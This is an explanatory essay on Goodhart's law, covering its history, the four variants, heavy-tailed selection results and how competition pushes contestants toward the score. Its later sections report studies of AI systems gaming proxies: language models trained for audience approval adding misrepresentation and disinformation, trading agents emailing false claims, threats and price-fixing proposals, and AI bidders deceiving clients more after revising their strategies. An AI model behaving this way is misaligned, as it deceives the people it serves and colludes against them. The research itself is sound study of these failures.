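# Goodhart's law in debate, benchmarks and other competitive evaluation

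## Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people use it as a target. A school that rewards its teachers for test scores will usually get higher scores, but not always better-educated pupils. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, and its use has spread from monetary policy to education, medicine and machine learning. Contests are a natural place to look for it because a debate tournament, a forecasting competition or a public ranking of AI models replaces something hard to observe, such as good reasoning or usefulness, with a score and rewards whoever scores highest.

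### Where the wordings come from

In the early 1970s, many central banks set targets for the money supply because they wanted to control inflation and had no direct means of doing so. Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, describes what happened in a short retrospective, *Goodhart's law* (2018). Each country tended to pick the monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting the money in an economy) whose past relationship with national income looked most stable. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of that, but the breakdowns looked worst in the aggregates chosen as targets, even though the others had been exposed to the same shocks.

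Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. Goodhart calls the remark a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The Lucas critique, named after Robert Lucas, soon gave economists a more rigorous form of the idea behind Goodhart's joke. People adapt their behaviour to the policy in force, so economists cannot use a relationship estimated under one policy to predict what will happen under another. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, finds Goodhart's version more pessimistic, because Lucas's critique lets forecasters build people's reactions into their models. Goodhart thinks his law is also slightly broader than the critique,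 because the authorities themselves want to be seen hitting a target and may ignore manipulation of it by the people they regulate.

The version of Goodhart's law that most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," appears in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article about the audit of British universities. One of Strathern's examples was the upper-second degree, which separates students less as more of them expect to get one. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) credit the reformulation to Keith Hoskin, who had written about accountability a year before Strathern's article, and credit Strathern with popularizing it.

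Campbell's law is probably older than either. The psychologist Donald T. Campbell, who wrote about how to evaluate social programmes, put forward versions of it from 1969 on. According to the law, the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Campbell thought achievement tests in schools were decent indicators as long as teachers taught in the ordinary way. Once the scores became the aim of teaching, they stopped indicating much and the teaching got worse too. Strathern's sentence concerns only the measure and omits this second harm.

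### Goal, proxy and optimisation pressure

None of these writers gave a formal definition. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) supplied one, building on four mechanisms that Scott Garrabrant had listed the year before. Its setting has a "regulator", who runs the system, and a set of possible states of the world. The goal, G, is each state's true worth to the regulator, who cannot observe it. The proxy, M, is a number that the regulator can observe for each state. The regulator sets a threshold c and allows only the states where M is at least c. For a university admitting students, the states are the applicants, G is how well each would do on the course, M is an exam mark and c is the mark needed for a place.

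Optimisation pressure is how hard the regulator, or anyone else, pushes the proxy up. In this simple setting, it is the height of c. Pressure can also come from effort, as when applicants hire tutors, or from training a machine-learning model, which adjusts the model step by step towards a higher score. A Goodhart effect occurs when any such pressure makes the statistical relationship between G and M collapse. The four variants are ways this can happen, and they often occur together.

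### The regressional variant

The model here is M = G + noise, where the noise is unbiased and nobody is cheating. Selecting for high M still selects for both high G and high noise, because both raise the score.

Suppose a contestant's score is the sum of goal and noise, which are independent and both follow bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. The best estimate of the goal value is the score multiplied by the goal's share of the total variance, 1/(1 + 1). A score of 3 therefore predicts a goal value of 1.5 on average, with the other 1.5 due to luck, and a score of 6 predicts a goal value of 3. The gap between score and goal widens from 1.5 to 3, but the goal value also rises. The gap is smaller when the noise varies less. If the noise had a quarter of the variance, a score of 3 would predict a goal value of 2.4.

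The standard everyday example is basketball. Height helps, so a team that knew only the candidates' heights should pick the tallest, but it would not get the best players that way. A player who is 6 feet 3 inches tall has won the NBA's Most Valuable Player award, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not make the league.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects, because it affects every measure that isn't exact. It is also the mildest. The option with the highest score is still the best bet, though its score tends to overstate how good it is. A regulator can look for a proxy that tracks the goal more closely, or shrink the winning score towards the average before relying on it. The regulator can also take a second measurement whose errors are independent of the first, and use one to pick the winner and the other to estimate how good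 the winner is. Machine-learning researchers do this when they keep some data out of training and use it only for testing. A company skips this step when it tries many private versions of a model on a ranking and publishes the top scorer.

### The extremal variant

Studies of how a proxy relates to a goal usually cover ordinary cases, but the relationship can be different at very high values of the proxy. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, was 8 feet 11 inches tall because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk. A line fitted to the heights and abilities of ordinary basketball players would have predicted that he was the best player of all time.

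Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two forms. In "model insufficiency", the rule connecting goal and proxy is the same everywhere, but the regulator has learned only a simplified version of it. A straight line may fit the observed range well because the curve's higher-order terms are small there, but selection then moves to the region where those terms are large. In a "change in regime", the rule changes beyond some point. In their formula, the goal G equals M + x when the proxy score M is at or below a boundary a, and M + y when it is above. They mention wind gauges, which may read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, so the relationship between measured wind and damage changes at the top of the scale.

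Garrabrant illustrates geometrically how selecting on a proxy can drive the goal down again even though the correlation between them is sound. Proxy and goal are plotted as two correlated bell curves, so that the points form a tilted cloud, but only points inside a circle around the centre are physically possible. A number of points are drawn at random and the one with the highest proxy is kept, a procedure AI researchers call best-of-N. With few draws, the winner tends to be good on the goal as well. With enough draws, the correlation stops mattering and the boundary alone determines the winner, which sits at the far edge of the circle in the proxy's direction, where the goal is zero.

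Suppose the proxy and the goal each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 before the cut, and the circle has radius 3. The average goal value at a given proxy score rises to about 1.45 at a score of 2.1, then falls to about 1.3 at 2.5, about 0.6 at 2.9 and 0 at 3. Roughly one draw in a million scores above 2.9, so the problem is very unlikely to affect a selector who takes a few hundred draws, but it will reliably affect one who takes many millions.

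The remedy is to aim for a high score rather than the highest possible one. Quantilization chooses at random from, say, the top tenth of options. Regularization subtracts a penalty from the score of any option that differs too much from familiar ones.

### The causal variant

So far the regulator has only chosen among existing states. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that changes the proxy. In Steele's example, wedding ring sales in April correlate with weddings in June and, a little less reliably, with births about a year later. A government that restricted ring sales to reduce births would fail, because couples can marry without a ring and have children without marrying.

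Manheim and Garrabrant separate three cases by where in the chain of causes the regulator acts, and a school can illustrate all of them.

In a shared-cause intervention, one factor drives both the goal and the metric, and the regulator acts on that factor. For example, scores on two different tests correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If the teacher drills test-taking until every pupil is good at it, only other factors still make the scores correlate. The pupils may be no worse off, or even better off, but the metric has become a poorer guide and more drilling will achieve less.

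An intermediary intervention acts on a link between the goal and the metric. For example, pupils' knowledge determines their marks through the answers they write. If a teacher dictates the answers, the marks give no information about what the pupils know.

Direct manipulation is cruder. The teacher changes the marks without changing anything that determines them. Steele's ring policy is another example, because it forces ring sales down without changing the couples' plans.

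Causal Goodhart often results from ignorance, but it can also occur without it. Someone can understand perfectly how wind speed varies across a region, build windmills where it is highest, and find that the windmills have slowed the wind. One way to tell this variant apart is to ask whether the problem would remain if the regulator only selected cases with high proxy values and did nothing to produce them. Causal Goodhart would disappear. For example, choosing between two algorithms by their test results cannot cause it, because the choice does not alter either algorithm. Where selection is not enough, the remedy is to work out the causal structure first and check that intervening on the proxy affects the goal.

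### The adversarial variant

The adversarial variant adds an agent that has its own aims and knows which proxy the regulator will use. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these cases by whether the regulator has offered the agent an incentive.

"Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" uses the name Campbell's law for cases where the regulator has not changed the agent's goal. The regulator's metric is the goal plus an error, M = G + X. The agent knows this metric and selects states first, using the product of its private goal and the same error X. Over all possible states, selecting on this product does not help the agent, because X is negative as often as it is positive. But the regulator then keeps only the states with high M, which tend to have positive X, and among those states the agent's earlier selection favours its own goal. For example, a supplier may know that a ministry buys whatever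 does best on a particular laboratory test. The supplier fills the market with products that score too well on the test and have a high profit margin, so when the ministry picks the top scorer, it picks the product the supplier most wants to sell.

In a cobra effect, the regulator rewards the agent for the metric, so the agent's goal becomes its old goal plus M. The name comes from a story, which Manheim and Garrabrant treat as possibly legend, that British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. In the model, the agent finds and increases another cause of the metric, one that the regulator had ignored or that had never varied before. A cobra effect can also occur without such a cause, when the incentive makes the agent search harder for high scores and the search produces regressional or extremal effects.

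There are few good remedies for the adversarial variant. A regulator can keep the proxy secret, as an employer might by not telling staff which figures count towards promotion, though a capable enough agent will work it out. Garrabrant also suggests choosing a proxy so simple, and optimising for it so hard, that an adversary can't add anything of its own to the winning option without slowing it down and making it lose. He does not recommend this approach, because optimising that hard risks causing the extremal variant.

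### When more pressure makes the goal worse

In the regressional example, optimizing harder produced a smaller gain than the score indicated, but in the circle example it eventually undid its own gains. Either outcome is possible even with plain additive noise and no boundary. Which one occurs depends on the tails of the error, meaning how quickly extreme errors become rare.

Under a bell curve, extreme values become rare very fast. Given that a value is at least four standard deviations above average, the chance that it is at least five above is under 1%. A distribution has a heavy tail if its extreme values thin out more slowly than any exponential curve, as the sizes of fortunes do. Thomas and Kwa (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, explain how tails affect selection on a score that is the sum of the goal and an error. If both have light tails, a huge score most likely comes from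 a fair amount of each, so harder selection keeps increasing the goal. If both have heavy tails, a huge score most likely comes from one enormous term and one ordinary term. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the goal's, the enormous term is almost always the error.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives exact conditions under which raising the threshold on a score eventually stops selecting for the goal. The score is the goal plus an independent error, and the goal has a finite mean. The first condition is that the error is "subexponential", meaning that for large x, the chance that two independent errors add up to more than x is about twice the chance that a single error exceeds x. A very large total therefore almost always comes from one large error. The second condition is that, as t grows, the chance that the goal exceeds t, even when multiplied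 by some power of t greater than 1, becomes negligible compared with the chance that the error exceeds t. If both conditions hold, the average goal value among candidates above the threshold returns to the average without selection as the threshold rises without limit. If instead the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, that average grows without limit.

Some readers of Thomas and Kwa objected to the word "catastrophic" for an outcome that is only back where it started. The reply was that, with independent error, nothing worse than the starting average is possible in the limit, and that the name echoes "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network loses one skill while it learns another. Whether the result counts as harm depends on the comparison, since extreme selection only wastes effort relative to no selection but loses all the gains of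 moderate selection.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, trace how the goal changes as selection pressure increases. They give the goal a fixed range from 0 to 1 and vary the distribution of the error. With exponentially distributed error, the goal improves and then plateaus, after which more pressure neither helps nor harms. With power-law error, which has a heavy tail, the goal improves and then falls sharply back to the unselected average, and the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates becomes negative. They explain that, under a power law, errors above a given threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to that threshold. A poor candidate needs a larger error than a good one to reach the same score, so the poor candidates who do reach it tend to exceed it by more.

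El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive from this a limit on how selective it is safe to be. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, it is unsafe to select more narrowly than the top 49%. At 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures assume that the goal is bounded and the error follows a power law. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power-law tail thinner than the error's, the damage began only at selections of around one in four million. When the goal's tail was thicker than the error's, the proxy became nearly perfect at the top.

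All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which is rarely true in practice. When a persuasive but wrong proposal fools an expert, for example, the expert's error depends on what is in the proposal. One commenter on Thomas and Kwa made this objection, and Kwa and colleagues concede that real cases seem to violate the assumption. Without independence, the results can be far worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, yet the selected goal value falls without limit because the error's tail is thickest where the goal is worst. The tail rule can also fail. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, where low goal values go with large errors, selection drives the goal to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter.

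Selecting for high proxy scores can fail even when the goal and the error are both drawn from bell curves. Thomas and Kwa discuss a case where the goal has a standard deviation of 1 and the error has a standard deviation of 2, except that the error disappears whenever the goal is more than one unit from average. The proxy is then exact for the best candidates, but the very highest scores all come from middling candidates with large errors, so the selected goal value can never exceed 1. If the error remained everywhere, that value would keep growing as selection became stronger.

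Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of whether errors are light-tailed or heavy-tailed in reward models, the programs that score an AI system's answers during training in place of a human rater. They had the models score tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. The scores mostly followed something close to a bell curve, though one set was ambiguous. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the test covered only two reward models, one small and one medium-sized. Maier, Maier and David (2025) are more pessimistic in *Take Goodhart Seriously*. They argue that nobody can write down the true goal for a general-purpose AI system, so nobody can measure the error's tail or locate the point at which further optimisation starts to do harm. They conclude that the harmful regime is a plausible default and that developers should accept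 a limit on optimisation. The premise seems right, but the conclusion needs more support, because not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy. Maier and colleagues add that a complex goal leaves many dimensions along which error can grow, which is a reason for suspicion but not a proof. The designer of an ordinary contest can take a simpler precaution and cap the score. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their catastrophic case, although, as the circle shows, a bounded set of possibilities can cause other problems.

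### Is the taxonomy right?

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes the four variants mainly on the grounds that the regressional one is not Goodhart's law and the adversarial one is too broad to be useful.

The critic argues that the regressional variant fits neither of the law's two famous wordings. Suppose taller players are better on average all the way up the scale, but height is an imperfect guide throughout. Selecting by height then gives imperfect results, but height was just as imperfect before anyone selected on it, so the relationship has not collapsed and height has not ceased to be a good measure. The critic considers it obvious that an imperfect measure yields imperfect choices, and would keep the name "Goodhart" for failures beyond that unavoidable error. The critic does concede that people underestimate how far even strongly correlated quantities diverge at the extremes,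 and that a regressional variant defined by that surprise would be worth having.

Correlation drops when one looks only at a narrow band of high scores. The critic mentions this but sets it aside as a technicality, yet it matters for contests. In the equal-variance example, score and goal have a correlation of 0.71 over the whole population, but only about 0.31 among those who score above 3. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for bell curves the correlation goes to zero as the threshold rises, while the goal value keeps growing, a combination they call "benign" Goodhart. Both sides therefore have a point, about different uses of the measure. Each extra point of score still predicts half a point of goal, but a score that separated strong entrants from weak ones is much less useful for telling finalists apart, which was Strathern's complaint about the upper-second degree.

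Goodhart's own case was also partly regressional. The central banks picked the aggregate with the best record, and a best record is partly luck, so the aggregate could be expected to do somewhat worse afterwards even if no bank or borrower changed its behaviour. This luck would explain why the chosen aggregates fell furthest from their past performance, but not why they became less reliable than the ones nobody chose. Some reaction to the targets is the likelier cause of that.

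The critic had softened on the adversarial variant by the time of writing, and accepts it as a good category that needs subdividing. One proposed division separates incentives whose highest-reward outcome is the wrong one from incentives that are roughly right overall but encourage bad behavior along the way. In an example of the second kind, a software agent learning to cross a room received penalties as it went, but leaving the room ended the exercise without a penalty, so it learned to leave at once. Another proposal is a separate class for corrupted information, where deceiving the person in charge is easier than doing the job. The critic had also disliked defining some variants statistically and one in terms of agents, but came to think that no single formalism would cover everything.

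Manheim replied that the 2018 paper had clarified some sub-cases of the extremal and causal variants, and had described the adversarial variant as less clear than the others and in need of further work. His later work led him to think that every failure involving several agents is really one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting aims or poor coordination. In some of these failures, many parties exhaust a shared resource, so they are not all cases of an employee acting against an employer's aims. If he is right, "adversarial" identifies who caused the failure, while the other three labels describe the mechanism. That would explain the breadth that bothered the critic, since an adversary may use any available mechanism.

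Only the adversarial variant requires a second agent. Regressional and extremal effects require only selection, so a scientist working alone will encounter them when picking the best of a thousand measurements. Causal effects require an intervention, which the regulator can make alone. A competition introduces the second agent because every entrant wants to win and most know the rules. It also selects only the highest scores, so a manipulative entrant needs to corrupt the measure only in the few extreme cases from which the winner will come.

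## Why competition makes participants aim at the score

People have some choice about how hard to pursue an ordinary target. A salesperson with a quota can meet it honestly, or miss the bonus rather than lie to a customer. In a contest, the outcome also depends on what the other contestants do, so someone who doesn't use a trick may lose to someone who does.

### Substance or show

Suppose two equally able debaters are preparing for a round. Each can work on substance, which produces a speech with a real quality of 10 and a score of 10, or on show, which adds 2 to the score and takes 1 from the quality. The higher score wins, and a coin toss settles ties. These are one debater's chances of winning:

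| | Rival chooses substance | Rival chooses show |
|---|---|---|
| Debater chooses substance | 50% | 0% |
| Debater chooses show | 100% | 50% |

Whatever the rival does, choosing show adds 50 percentage points to the debater's chance of winning. The same is true for the rival, so both choose show. Each still wins half the time, but the quality of both speeches has fallen from 10 to 9. If the debaters care about quality at all, this is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The scores have risen from 10 to 12, so an organiser who looked only at scores would think the standard had improved.

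A debater who cares about quality will still switch from substance to show if the prize is large enough. Switching gains the debater half the value of the prize but lowers quality by one unit, so a debater will stay with substance only if that unit matters to them more than half the prize. An organiser who raises the prize to attract more effort therefore also makes show more tempting. Luck in the judging makes it less tempting. If scores vary by much more than 2 points from one judge to the next, show improves the odds of winning only slightly, although real merit also counts for less.

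### Why no score is good enough

If the organiser instead gave a certificate to everyone who scored at least 10, both debaters would earn it with substance and neither would gain anything from show. A pass mark can still tempt people who expect to fall just below it to cheat, but anyone safely above it has no reason to.

When contestants are ranked, no score guarantees a win, because a rival may score higher. If both debaters score 10, either can win by moving to 12. If both score 12, another trick with the same effect on score and quality would win with 14 and reduce quality to 8. This stops only when the tricks run out or when the prize no longer justifies the next one for a contestant.

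Academic hiring works much like this. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) cites figures showing that evolutionary biologists newly hired by the CNRS, France's national research agency, had an average of 12.5 publications in 2005 and 22 in 2013. More co-authorship may explain part of the rise, but a candidate with a typical 2005 record would have looked weak in 2013, however good the papers were.

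Organisers rank people because they often have only one job or trophy to give. Braganza (2022) points out in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* that ranking requires a single scale, so somebody has to compress a lot of information into one number. Anything that number leaves out cannot help a contestant win. A fixed standard can avoid some of this compression by setting a separate minimum for each thing that matters, as a driving test does.

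### Incentive: effort goes where the reward is

The two debaters chose showmanship because it was rewarded. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) presents the classic economic model of this problem, in which employees have several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

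In a simple version of the model, a teacher divides effort between a measured duty, t₁, and an unmeasured one, t₂. The employer observes only x, which is t₁ plus random error, and pays a wage of β + αx, where β is a fixed sum and α is the reward for each point. How tiring the work is depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂, not on how the teacher divides it. Since only effort on the measured duty raises the expected wage, the teacher puts all the effort into that duty if α is above zero, however small.

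When α is zero, the teacher has no financial reason to prefer either duty. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without extra pay and are willing to divide it as the employer asks. They then prove that a fixed wage can be the best contract. In their example, a homeowner can measure a building contractor's punctuality but not his care or courtesy. If the job is worthless without care, any bonus for punctuality does more harm than good, even if the contractor doesn't mind financial risk.

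The result is less stark if the duties help each other. Teaching basic skills might make it easier to teach pupils to think, in which case the best reward for test scores is higher. The argument over teachers' pay is therefore partly about whether the two kinds of teaching compete for the same hours or support each other. A similar question applies to any contest. Practising clear delivery may help a debater reason clearly, but memorising crowd-pleasing lines probably doesn't.

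Holmstrom and Milgrom were writing about pay contracts, but a contest has no steady rate per point. An extra point is worth nothing to a contestant who is far ahead or far behind, and may be worth the whole prize to one who is level with a rival. The pull away from unmeasured work is therefore strongest in close contests. An employer can reduce α, or give the measurable duties to one worker and the rest to another. A tournament organiser can make the prizes more equal, but can't divide the duties in the same way, because each debater is responsible for the accuracy of their own arguments.

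### Selection: winners get copied

A showy style can also spread among debaters who never chose it as a tactic. Some may speak that way naturally, and if they win and coaches teach beginners to speak like last year's champions, the style will become more common each year. Everyone involved may sincerely believe it is good debating.

Smaldino and McElreath simulated this process in science, using 100 laboratories that never cheat. Each laboratory puts effort, on a scale from 1 to 100, into avoiding false positives, which are reports of effects that don't exist. More effort means fewer false positives but also fewer studies. Journals accept every positive result on a new question and no negative ones. At each step, an old laboratory closes and a new one opens. The new laboratory copies the methods of the most successful of ten laboratories picked at random, with small random changes. Over many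 generations, effort fell to very low levels and false findings filled the journals.

Their equations show how strong the pressure is. Suppose one hypothesis in ten is true and every laboratory detects 80% of true effects. A laboratory at the starting effort of 75 reports an effect in 5% of the cases where there is none. A laboratory at the minimum effort of 1 does so in 67% of those cases and completes 1.6 times as many studies. The low-effort laboratory therefore publishes nearly nine times as many positive findings, but about 88% of them are false, compared with 36% for the high-effort laboratory.

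*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the simulation from its written description. The rebuild confirmed the main conclusion. It also uncovered a coding error that had hidden a temporary boom in repeat studies, but effort still collapsed despite the boom.

A simulation can show only that the mechanism is possible. For evidence from real science, Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power, the chance that a study will detect an effect that exists. In papers published from 1960 to 2011, average power to detect small effects was 24%, and it did not improve despite decades of advice. Selection would explain this, but so would scientists knowingly running small, cheap studies to publish more. Smaldino and McElreath think both are probably happening.

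The distinction matters for the choice of remedy. A code of conduct may persuade people who choose a tactic deliberately, but it does much less against selection, because those who follow it win less often and so have fewer imitators. Suppose ten equally able debaters compete for one prize that each values as much as 4.5 units of quality. If four of them choose show, each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth about 1.1 units, which is slightly more than the one unit of quality they give up. A fifth would reduce the value of that chance to 0.9 units, so the other six stay with substance. The winner is still certain to be one of the four who chose show, and next year's beginners will study the winner.

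In Braganza's simulation, which combines individual choice with selection, selection pressure alone would have produced practices aimed entirely at the proxy. People's commitment to the shared goal prevented this, but the pressure still limited how far they could pursue that goal. Braganza calls this condition "lock-in". It may explain why scientists keep using measures that many of them dislike.

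### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when developers train language models to win over an audience. The title refers to an essay in which the ancient god Moloch stands for competition that makes people sacrifice what they value.

The experiments used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in three settings. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. In each case, a model wrote two competing messages from the same source. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini then played twenty people with different life stories, who each read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and picked one.

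One training method taught the model to imitate whichever message the majority preferred. This method selects winning messages and discards losing ones, without any reward for dishonesty. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict what the audience members had thought. The models had instructions to stay truthful throughout. El and Zou then compared the trained models with the originals on new products, candidates and articles, and used GPT-4o to check the messages against their sources.

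These are the results for text feedback. The last two columns give the share of messages that GPT-4o flagged for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other settings).

| Setting | Model | Wins against the original model | Flagged before training | Flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
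| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Five of the six pairs got worse, but Llama's social media posts became both more accurate and more popular. Populist rhetoric rose in both models' campaign statements, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Both models' social media posts also encouraged unsafe behaviour slightly more often.

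The study's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, is for Qwen's posts and amounts to about three more flagged posts in every hundred. Some of the errors were also small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78. For sales and elections, the abstract pairs gains with harms from a different model or training method, so these pairs of percentages do not describe any single trained model.

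El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from the original Llama and the trained one. The trained model won 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. So training did make the model more persuasive to people, at least in sales. Training on human choices might not produce the same dishonesty, however, because, as El and Zou note, real people may know facts that expose a fabrication and may punish it.

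The harms also depended on the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of life stories. The gains in popularity were as large or larger. Misrepresentation in sales still rose by an average of 18% over its original level, and populism by 19%, but election disinformation did not change on average and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The sales and populism results are therefore the most robust.

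The experiment doesn't separate the effect of competition from the effect of seeking approval in general. A model trained without a rival to raise its own rating from the same audience might have drifted just as far. The competitors also never responded to each other's messages. When one pitch invented a silicone case for a watch, no competitor could point out that the product description didn't mention silicone.

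### Competition as a cure

Some people draw the opposite conclusion, that contests resist Goodhart's law because it applies to static objectives. A candidate who finds a loophole in a fixed exam can keep using it until the examiner notices, but an opponent who adapts keeps changing what it takes to win. They argue that each successful trick gives the next opponent a reason to study it and prepare a reply, so only work that holds up in general survives a long series of such attacks. The opponent doesn't need to be wise or public-spirited, and has far more reason than any examiner to look for the flaw, having just lost because of it.

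In the substance-or-show example, neither debater could respond to the other. Suppose each can now try to expose the other's show, that an attempt succeeds with probability p, and that a successful exposure takes away more than the 2 points show had gained. A debater who chooses substance then beats a rival who chose show with probability p and loses with probability 1 − p, while debaters who make the same choice each win half the time. If p is greater than one half, substance is the better choice against either kind of rival, so competition protects quality even though the prize and the debaters' characters are unchanged.

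An exposure succeeds only if the opponent can detect the trick, gains by exposing it, and has a judge who recognises the exposure as sound. If each of these has an independent 80% chance, p is 0.51, which is barely enough. At 70% each, p is 0.34 and both debaters go back to show.

As the number of contestants grows, show must be exposed more reliably for substance to be the better choice. Suppose ten equal contestants compete for one prize and nine choose substance. The tenth has a 10% chance of winning with substance and a 1 − p chance with show, where p is the probability that show is exposed. Substance is the better choice only if p is above 90%.

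Smaldino and McElreath found the same difficulty when they let the laboratories in their model check each other's work. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what a new publication was worth. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort fell more slowly but still reached its minimum. In a simplified version of the model, careful laboratories could do better on average once checking was common, but the top performers, which a contest rewards and others copy, were careless laboratories that had escaped detection.

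Detection depends on what the opponent can find out. A debater hears everything the other side says but may be unable to tell during a round that a statistic is invented. Scientists have more time to check, but by one estimate that Smaldino and McElreath cite, they repeat less than 1% of psychological studies. Detection also requires the two sides to stay fairly evenly matched. If one becomes much better at inventing tricks than the other is at finding them, the pressure against using them disappears, which is why some developers train AI critics alongside the systems they criticise.

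Contestants have the clearest motive to expose cheating when there are only two sides, because one side's loss is the other's win. With more contestants, the one who investigates a cheat does all the work but shares the benefit with everyone else. Rivals who use the same trick may also prefer to keep quiet about it, or may cooperate against the people the contest should serve. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year. Across 13 leading models, 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, a threat or an attempt at collusion. Around a fifth of these involved collusion, such as a proposal to fix the prices of snacks and water. An agent that had recently received a bad email from a rival had 1.65 times the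 odds of sending one back.

These agents had no judge to complain to, so the study provides little evidence about contests that have one. It also has no comparable figure for models working alone, so it cannot show that competition caused the behaviour. Many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Among the flagged emails for which Li and colleagues could read a summary of the agent's reasoning, the summary confirmed a bad intention in only 15%.

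The judge's part is the hardest to guarantee. Contestants facing an adaptive opponent have no fixed rulebook to exploit, but they can exploit the judge's errors instead. The tricks that survive will tend to be those an opponent can't explain to the judge convincingly in the time available. *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a bidding contest in which this problem is severe. Two AI bidders compete for a client's contract, each with a private description of its real abilities, costs and delivery times. The client sees only what the bidders say, while a separate auditor compares their statements with the private descriptions.

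When bidders submitted a single proposal each, with no instructions about deception, between 84% and 94% of sessions contained at least one falsehood, depending on the model. When they could question each other over several rounds, the range was 80% to 92%. Longer exchanges give more opportunities to lie, so these figures may understate any restraining effect of questioning. The share of turns containing deception was somewhat lower with questioning, at 34% to 52%, compared with 36% to 64% for single proposals. But the client couldn't look anything up, and a bidder who challenged a false claim could offer only another unsupported statement.

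Ying and colleagues then let each of six models revise its strategy after one session, with no guidance about honesty. All six won more often and deceived in a larger share of their turns. GPT-5, for example, went from winning 6% of contests to 48%, while its share of deceptive turns rose from 64% to 78%. But when the instructions for revising favoured truthful strategies, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every contest, although about 40% of its turns still contained some deception. GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor, and the client had to choose based only on the conversation. A client who could also check with a bidder's previous customers would be much harder to fool.

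## Forecasting contests that reward only the winner

The judge of a forecasting contest can check whether the event happened, so forecasters can't mislead the judge the way bidders could mislead the client in the bidding contest, who had only their word to go on. Scoring rules also give a forecaster working alone the best expected score for reporting their true beliefs. If forecasters in a contest still report probabilities that differ from their beliefs, the most likely cause is the competition itself. The organiser wants accurate probabilities, and often wants to find the best forecaster too, but uses finishing first as the proxy.

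### A score that rewards honesty

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting in the 1950s, is the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who reports 0.6 scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster believes the probability of an event is q and reports r. The expected loss is q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r², which simplifies to (r − q)² + q(1 − q). The report affects only the first term, which is smallest when r equals q. If q is 0.6, the expected loss is 0.24 for an honest report, 0.2401 for a report of 0.61, and 0.40 for a report of 1.0.

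A rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the loss were the plain gap instead of its square, the same forecaster would expect to lose 0.48 by reporting 0.6 but only 0.40 by reporting 1.0. Some studies of AI forecasters report accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 0.5. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that this measure also gives no reason to report honest probabilities.

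### Eleven forecasters and one prize

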